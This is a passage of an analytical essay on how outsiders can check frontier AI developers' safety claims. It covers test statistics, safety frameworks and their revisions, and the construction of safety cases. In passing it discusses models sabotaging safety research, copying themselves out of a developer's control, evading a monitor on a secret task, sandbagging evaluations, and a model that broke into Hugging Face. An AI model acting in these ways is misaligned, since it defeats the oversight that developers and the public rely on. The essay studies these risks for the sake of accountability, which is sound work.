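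2. Companies' claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove them cleanly.
3. No company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions.
4. Lasting safety will probably require common technical standards across the industry. To discuss them, people first need a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.

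She concludes that outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence, the way scientists do, instead of checking the claims companies happen to have made.

The complaint about imprecision is fair for the headline ratings, but not for every claim beneath them. For example, Anthropic told Congress that its released safeguards would have stopped three break-ins, a claim specific enough that later tests could find an exception in one product.

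Her point about coverage is harder to answer. The August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. For misalignment, it lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself out of the company's control, and claims that its analysis of threats is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks answering eight dangers doesn't count for much if the company had already worked out how to handle them. METR found a similar gap in February's argument about automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work. Even if that was true, a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress dramatically.

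Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* also favours compiling the evidence on risk and warns that publishing safety cases alone would have "bad epistemic effects".

The opposing view is that investigators need claims to know what to look for. Charles Darwin wrote in 1861 that an observation must be for or against some view to be useful. METR's review of the February report supports this. Anthropic had not marked its main claims, so the reviewers picked out five and judged the reasoning behind each one and whether they agreed with it. They found a weak step in the reasoning, because they agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research but were uncertain whether that was enough to call the risk low. In August Anthropic numbered its claims, so Mowshowitz could go through them one at a time. For instance, he rejected the claim about mitigating unnoticed misalignment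 because a company is unlikely to have guarded against something it failed to notice.

Cotra wants investigators to form testable hypotheses rather than search at random, so the two positions differ only on who writes the hypotheses. If the company writes them, it can steer attention towards dangers it knows how to address. If only outsiders write them, the company commits to nothing and can say afterwards that any finding fits its view. Since the company decides whether to release the model, it should at least have to state the claims behind that decision. Investigators can then add any it left out.

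### How much a clean test record proves

Even when a safety claim is worded precisely, nobody can test directly for a rare catastrophe. Developers cannot stage one, and an ordinary set of tests will almost certainly miss one that would happen once in a million uses.

Statisticians can say how much a clean record proves. Suppose that a system fails independently with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

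(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the result is known as the rule of three.

| Independent trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-in incidents, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of producing none.

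Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagined an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is then *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of another 9,000. To be more confident than that, the observer needs strong reasons beyond the program's operating record.

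A good track record with similar products is some evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it sounds. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who initially considered every success rate equally likely should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Anthropic argues partly from experience with its earlier models that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. By this formula, even if ten earlier models were all known to be free of such misalignment, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the next one has it. Even that estimate assumes the new model resembles the old ones, and developers build new models to be more capable.

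Running enough trials is easier for AI than for aircraft. If each trial takes ten minutes, 3 million trials would take 57 years one after another, but about three weeks with 1,000 running at once. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same change in ordinary software as computers became cheaper. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is faithful and the scoring is right. Three million slight variations on one prompt are not 3 million independent trials, and running more trials cannot make up for a test that does not resemble real use.

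### Intermediate claims that can fail

A developer can still make claims that could be proved false long before a catastrophe. For example, to sabotage its developer, a model probably has to pursue a hidden aim without revealing it in its written reasoning or its actions. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities of this kind. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, so a precise prediction would be useful here. A developer could predict that in 300 attempts a model will never complete a secret second task without a monitor noticing. One success would refute the prediction. If all 300 attempts failed, the developer could conclude, at 95% confidence, that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time in tests like these.

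A developer can combine several modest claims into a very strong one by assuming that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a harmful act has to get past a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer, and each has stopped 300 attempts out of 300. Under that assumption, if each misses at most 1% of attempts, all three together miss at most one in a million. The developer's 900 trials then appear to support a claim that would otherwise require 3 million.

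The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli found no way to justify it for critical software in which several teams write separate versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the versions tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for everybody. Similarly, an attack that gets past a filter may well get past a monitor built on a similar model. If the three safeguards miss exactly the same attacks, the bound for all three together is still 1%. A more useful prediction would be that the monitor and the reviewer will catch a stated share of the attacks that get past the filter.

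Other intermediate claims are about tasks that a model will not manage. Anthropic tests how well a model can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on this test and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. The company could announce the score at which it would stop calling the risk low, and keep to that score as its models approached it. The survey question about entry-level researchers already specified a model, a task and a three-month limit, so later events could help show whether the answer was right. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

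Such predictions can become outdated quickly. In mid-January 2026 Cotra forecast what AI would and would not be able to do by the end of the year. By early March, her forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete already looked too cautious. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how she later decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but found the answer less clear when she came to score it. A developer that makes this kind of claim needs to give it an end date and say in advance who will judge it and by what rule.

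A developer may also run out of tasks that its model can't do. Anthropic relied on a survey of its staff in February because its models had already reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work. Once a model can do all the tasks, the developer has to base its safety claim on how the model behaves and how well the safeguards work.

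## Commitments: what a published safety framework promises

Even if a model is too weak to be dangerous, some later model will be strong enough, so a developer also has to say what it will do when that happens. Developers make these promises in their safety frameworks, which also contain claims, forecasts and hopes that readers can easily mistake for promises.

A developer's claims should fit the facts, while its conduct should fit its commitments. An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows the difference. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective has. A commitment is like the shopping list, and a claim is like the detective's record.

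Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) contains commitments and two weaker kinds of statement, forecasts and aspirations. "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a commitment. Anthropic's statement that it expects to keep meeting its recommended standard on misaligned AI but "cannot make guarantees" is a forecast. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is an aspiration, a list of goals for its security and safety work that it says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic would break its word if it stopped publishing Risk Reports, whereas a failed forecast would show that it had misjudged the future, and a missed goal might show only that it had aimed too high.

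A statement that uses the word "will" can still commit a developer to very little. Anthropic says it "will strive to avoid" making a roadmap goal less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it has tried.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

The central promise in most frameworks is that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, set out this form of promise in a 2024 report, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. To check such a commitment, an outsider needs to know the threshold, the test for it, the safeguard, who decides, what happens if the safeguard is missing, who can change the rule, and how the public would find out.

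The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4 with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (one example) | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help |
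| Test | Not fixed: the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" | Automated tests with preset warning scores, expert studies where needed, then "holistic judgment" |
| Safeguard | "We will maintain or improve" current protections against chemical and biological weapons; at higher thresholds, mostly research projects, monitoring and reports | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level |
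| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on comparison with rivals | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them |
| If the safeguard is missing | "We will delay", but only in certain situations involving competitors | "Halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards for the Critical level |
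| Who may change the rule | The chief executive and the officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes |
| How the public learns | A new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of changes; regular risk reports | "We will release information" about test results for major releases, possibly redacted |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board. OpenAI makes the firmer promise about what happens if safeguards are missing, while Anthropic gives more detail about who must approve a decision and what it will publish. At both companies, insiders decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

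OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it has already identified, and only if they are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the promise doesn't cover dangers that are unforeseen or can't be measured.

Google DeepMind's commitments are less firm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) opens by describing itself as a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks". Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 the company added a second kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that addition but calls the new section on governance "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Version 3.1 was also the first to appear without a press release. The company instead added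 a passage about it to the previous September's announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025), where few readers would have looked for news.

In its first framework, from February 2025 and since replaced, Meta promised to stop developing any model whose risk it rated critical. But it promised to protect that model from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

xAI set the limits that are easiest to check. In its framework of August 2025, it said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a public test called MASK. An outsider can run that second test, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

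### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so by 6 August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

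Other work on the model continued. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements by 18 August, but many other tasks and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. OpenAI also disclosed that, after the Hugging Face incident, it had paused training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

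Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the condition for halting was met. Throughout August, the company said only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it said Astra was Critical, it also said it had the necessary safeguards. On its own account, then, it never had a model that was definitely Critical without adequate protection, so the duty to halt never arose. A stricter reader would say development should have stopped on 6 August, since the rule was meant to prevent work on such a dangerous model before the company knew how to protect it. The framework gives OpenAI some support, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models forecast to become Critical, and OpenAI did add them.

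OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watches. But the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An if-then commitment doesn't work if the developer fails to notice that its condition has been met.

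Outsiders also can't tell what standard Astra's safeguards had to meet. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity tests of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), up from 59% for its predecessor, but did not say what rate would have been too low. When version 2 of the Preparedness Framework appeared, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

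### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework also covers what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

The clause itself is narrower than that summary suggests. It allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires, provided that it:

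- rigorously confirms what the rival has done;
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the adjustment publicly;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 90, 60 and 20 out of 100. If the first two both have this clause, the last condition would let them drop to 21. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each developer applies it separately. If ten developers each add a tenth as much risk as another, more careless developer already poses, each can call its own share small, even though together they double the risk.

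The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment is valuable because it lets the public examine when and why the adjustment was made. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic used a similar argument about rivals to justify removing its promise to pause development unilaterally. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which called for stronger safeguards as models became more capable. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable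 of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

That commitment always had exceptions. The first version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also relaxed some details. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. On a page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists ways it fell short of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one domain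 to establish the required safety margin. It considered the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees intent on theft, from the threats its third safety level had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

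Version 3, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" development that had outrun its safety measures. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue from them that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out by the end.
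- **Slow government action.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act by the time its models became this capable, but American federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that reaches the threshold for automated research, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong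 safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a developer would be under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either promise applies. It adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes significant responsibility for the change, which he had been urging for about a year. He accepts that people could easily think the company had been "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*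 recalls Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation about the policy, that it was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. The written exceptions in earlier versions support Anthropic's case, but not by much if its own staff were telling people the commitment was firmer.

### Changing the threshold for automated research

Anthropic has continued to revise the threshold for automated research. In February it said that one way to reach the threshold was to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers wondered whether this meant doubling progress itself or only researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic confirmed that it meant progress. For example, if a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, models advance by a factor of 9, and in a year at double the pace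 they would advance by a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

In July, about five weeks before its second company-wide risk report, Anthropic ruled out another reading of the threshold. If AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant or made it fall, Anthropic would not count the threshold as reached. The threshold requires a pace at least double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI made a significant contribution. Suppose that earlier rate was 1 unit a year, and that progress would now have fallen to 0.4 without AI but instead runs at 1.2. AI has tripled the pace and accounts for two-thirds of the progress, but the pace is still below the 2 units a year that the threshold requires.

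Anthropic made this clarification because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may well stay steady. That aim is sensible, but the same definition also determines when the promises to delay apply and when the company must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. A reasonable clarification can therefore postpone several duties at once, while METR thinks the company's models may already have passed an earlier warning threshold.

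Other amendments made the policy stricter. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in a public risk report.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic responds to the laws that require safety frameworks partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The law may apply to only one of the documents, so readers have to check which one contains a given promise. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker document of this kind, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended this as flexibility.

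OpenAI has a similar arrangement, though its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is weaker only on some points. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework because it thought the danger did not meet the criteria, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

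### Studies of whether companies keep their promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and gave credit only for conduct that companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

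This method can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that does the promised work without disclosing it, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. A low score therefore means only that outsiders can't confirm the company kept its promise.

METR's index records which signatories of the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, though METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. The signatories also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic signed the commitments in 2024, and its present refusal to commit unilaterally is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds, but then the promise has little content. Counting published frameworks would not reveal this problem, because Anthropic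 has published one.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept or specified the capability at which they would pause development.

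A high rating for a safety framework doesn't show that the company follows it, and a company could raise its rating by promising something it later abandons. Anthropic has promised to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures. This review would catch a late risk report, but by design it would not cover whether the report's conclusion was right.

### When revision is learning and when it is escape

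Critics such as Mowshowitz want thresholds to bind even when crossing one doesn't seem to matter. If a company makes an exception whenever it thinks the danger is low, the rule can't protect people when the company underestimates the danger, which is what the rule was meant to do.

A strict rule would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 models cross a threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. Their developers judge each model correctly 80% of the time and waive the rule when they think a model is harmless. They will release 72 harmless models and 2 dangerous ones. A strict rule would have held back all 74, preventing 2 dangerous releases but causing 72 needless delays. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release is more than 36 times as bad as a needless delay, which it certainly would be if it led to a catastrophe.

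The main argument for flexibility is that a developer that stops alone may not prevent the catastrophe. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, the strict rule prevents only 0.2 catastrophes on average, and the ratio rises from 36 to 360. Anthropic argues that a pause could even make the world less safe, in which case no ratio would justify the delay. It reasons that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

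This argument depends on what rivals would do, and if every developer makes it, each can point to the others and nobody stops. Anthropic conceded in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund see value in the company's honesty about its constraints but worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

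Rules written early can also be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety margin between the model it tested and one that might be dangerous, but the company later found that nobody could measure this margin with confidence. Keeping the rule would have protected no one, so dropping it was a correction based on what the company had learned, although a cautious company would have replaced it with an equally demanding requirement that it could measure.

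The change of 14 May 2025 looks more like a way to avoid a commitment, because Anthropic made it only days before it had to meet the standard. Anthropic's reason was that someone seeking help with a biological weapon would more likely trick the released model than steal its weights. This may be correct, but Anthropic could have reached that conclusion months earlier.

Version 3 is a harder case. Anthropic explained its reasons at length and made the change before reaching the safety levels it thought it could not manage alone. But one of those reasons was that the safeguards were too hard for a single company to achieve, and for its roadmap, Anthropic regards "we couldn't do it" as a bad reason to lower a goal. Only the argument about rivals could justify the change, so Anthropic should show that its rivals would press on.

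Companies could make revisions to their frameworks easier to judge. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object. It could give several weeks' notice and keep any model already in training under the old rule, so that it could not change a threshold for a model about to cross it. OpenAI could state which of its decisions about Astra would have been different under its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

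## Safety cases: joining claims to evidence

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model if its thresholds are too high. The developer can build a safety case around the framework by arguing, for example, that a model is below every threshold, but Buhl and colleagues point out that it must also explain why models below those thresholds are safe enough.

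The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), which engineers usually call Defence Standard 00-56, gives a widely cited definition. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

Under the standard, a system can count as safe and still carry some risk. The contractor has to show that this risk is at least tolerable, and that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. The standard also requires more argument and evidence for systems that are riskier, more complex or less familiar, and frontier AI models may well be all three.

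### From nuclear reactors to AI models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a shift in regulation, from prescribing every precaution to setting goals and requiring operators to show how they met them. The reasoning was that operators know their own plant best and that detailed rules go out of date when technology changes quickly.

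Other industries followed, usually after a disaster. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and from 1992 British law required offshore operators to produce safety cases. Railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash. High-rise housing followed most recently, after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew quickly in 2024. Feakins and colleagues trace most of the later work to two papers from that year, one by Buhl's group and the other, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned them in their frameworks.

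An oil platform has one location and one purpose, whereas millions of people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues concede that it is "virtually impossible" to assess every way such a model could cause harm. They suggest that developers may have to make safety cases for narrower uses as models become more capable.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch what each might contain for a current model:

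- **Scope:** a model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account, while an AI monitor reports suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts. Beyond that, the developer must write a new one.
- **Objective:** a chance below 1 in 10 million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- **Arguments:** the model does not cross any of several "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and a model below those lines cannot cause such an event.
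- **Evidence:** expert consultations, test reports and the findings of outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

By the rule of three, confirming that objective by observation would require 30 million years of operation without such events. The argument therefore has to connect evidence a developer can collect, such as test scores, to a conclusion the developer cannot test directly.

A safety case connects claims to evidence through a hierarchy. Broad claims at the top rest on narrower ones, down to claims that evidence can support directly. One way to move down the hierarchy is decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, such as one for each type of attack. This works only if the list of parts is complete. Another is substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as replacing a claim about real hacking with one about a hacking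 test. This works only if the two are similar enough.

Engineers usually draw the hierarchy as a diagram, in one of two common notations. Their main elements roughly correspond.

| Role in the safety case | Claims-Arguments-Evidence | Goal Structuring Notation |
|---|---|---|
| A statement the developer wants to establish | Claim | Goal |
| The reason lower statements support a higher one | Argument | Strategy |
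| Test results, documents and other data | Evidence | Solution |
| Conditions on which the reasoning depends | Often a side-claim attached to the argument | Context, assumption or justification, each with its own symbol |

Claims-Arguments-Evidence is simpler than Goal Structuring Notation, which is well established in Britain. About three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation by 2014, according to Feakins and colleagues. The consultancy Adelard sensibly advises that the content of a safety case matters more than its notation.

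### A worked example: arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives developers an outline for arguing that a model is too weak to create a serious cyber risk. The following example applies it to an imaginary Model X, with invented test scores.

The top-level claim is that Model X poses no unacceptable risk. The developer splits this claim by type of danger, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and makes a separate case for each. This step fails if the list omits a major danger, or if several individually acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues develop only the cyber branch. They set no numerical limit for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model meets one.

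Next, the developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. These categories cover every attack by definition, but nobody can test a model for an attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer therefore offers a procedure for revising the safety case, an emergency plan for taking the model offline, and evidence that it monitors how people use the model. Goemans and colleagues identify two defeaters: an attack might do its damage before anyone notices, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't recall them.

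For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. It should test at least those whose attacks require the least skill. In the template's example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The claim is that Model X cannot raise this person's ability to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure to the level of an "apprentice" with one to three years' professional experience.

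One defeater is that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list may leave them out. Working with national security agencies could help. Relying on the easiest risk models is also a problem. Goemans and colleagues reason that an AI system that fails at basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, but AI abilities are uneven, so a system might fail at a task novices find easy and still succeed at one experts find hard.

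Testers cannot let Model X attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. These are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Suppose non-experts with only an internet search solve 6 of 40 exercises on average, and apprentices solve 16. The developer sets its threshold at 11 to leave a safety margin below the apprentices' score.

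These numbers are useful only if success at the exercises predicts success in real attacks. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead a developer to choose tasks its model does badly on. Adding up scores on separate tasks can also hide what the model could do by combining skills. The human comparison is uncertain too, since volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would.

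Suppose Model X, with occasional help from a tester, solves 8 of the 40 tasks. The developer still has to show that 8 is close to the model's real limit. If users could add tools that let it solve 5 more, it would reach 13 and cross the threshold. To account for the most skilled attackers, testers following the template therefore keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further work brings little gain.

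The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main evidence against it would come from training the model on worked examples of the tasks, because such training would make it hard for an ability to stay hidden. The defeaters are that the examples may suit the model poorly and that a hostile state may have better ones, such as a private database of security flaws. A lower threshold gives some protection against both.

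The template relies on two assumptions that have no evidence behind them. It assumes that only the choice of tasks and the threshold could make the proxy tasks inadequate, and that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a model's score could understate its ability. A sceptical reviewer should probably start with these assumptions.

### Other kinds of argument

A developer can use this template only while its model is weak. OpenAI could not have used it for Astra, its first Critical-rated model. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer might make:

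- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the model could not cause a catastrophe with its present safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but would not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

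Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the later arguments as models become more powerful, but researchers understand the inability argument best. Buhl and colleagues note that the other arguments, which developers will need when the stakes are higher, lack well-established methods.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a January 2026 paper, gives a longer classification that includes comparisons with other systems and arguments based on compliance with recognised standards. A comparison can be useful, but a model no worse than its rivals may still be dangerous. An argument that relies only on standards brings back the rule-following approach that safety cases were meant to replace.

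### How confident a reviewer can be

A defeater can undermine a safety case's claim, its evidence, or the link between them. News that someone had used Model X to break into a power company would count against the claim. A bug in the scoring program would undermine the evidence. If the practice systems turned out to be much simpler than real ones, the scores would still be correct, but they would no longer support the claim.

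Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby gave defeaters a central place in Assurance 2.0, an approach they introduced in 2020. They ask the developer to justify the belief that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion, a standard called indefeasibility. Where possible, the supporting claims should logically guarantee the claim they support. "Model X failed the tests, so it cannot help attackers" does not meet this requirement, but it would if the developer added the claim that any model able to help attackers would have passed. A reviewer could then challenge that claim directly. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the developer to record any remaining doubts and explain why they are small enough to accept.

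Indefeasibility is hard to achieve for frontier AI because relevant information keeps arriving. A new jailbreak or better tools could overturn the case for Model X within weeks. The developer can limit the case to a short period or add a margin for improvements, but it has to guess how large.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could express their confidence in each claim as a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. Goemans and colleagues' template treats each claim as either true or false, but they list quantifying confidence as a question for future research.

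Suppose that an argument needs five claims to be true, and that a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The reviewer should therefore be only about 77% confident in the argument. To reach 95%, the reviewer would need to be about 99% confident in each claim. With twenty claims at 95% each, overall confidence would fall to 36%.

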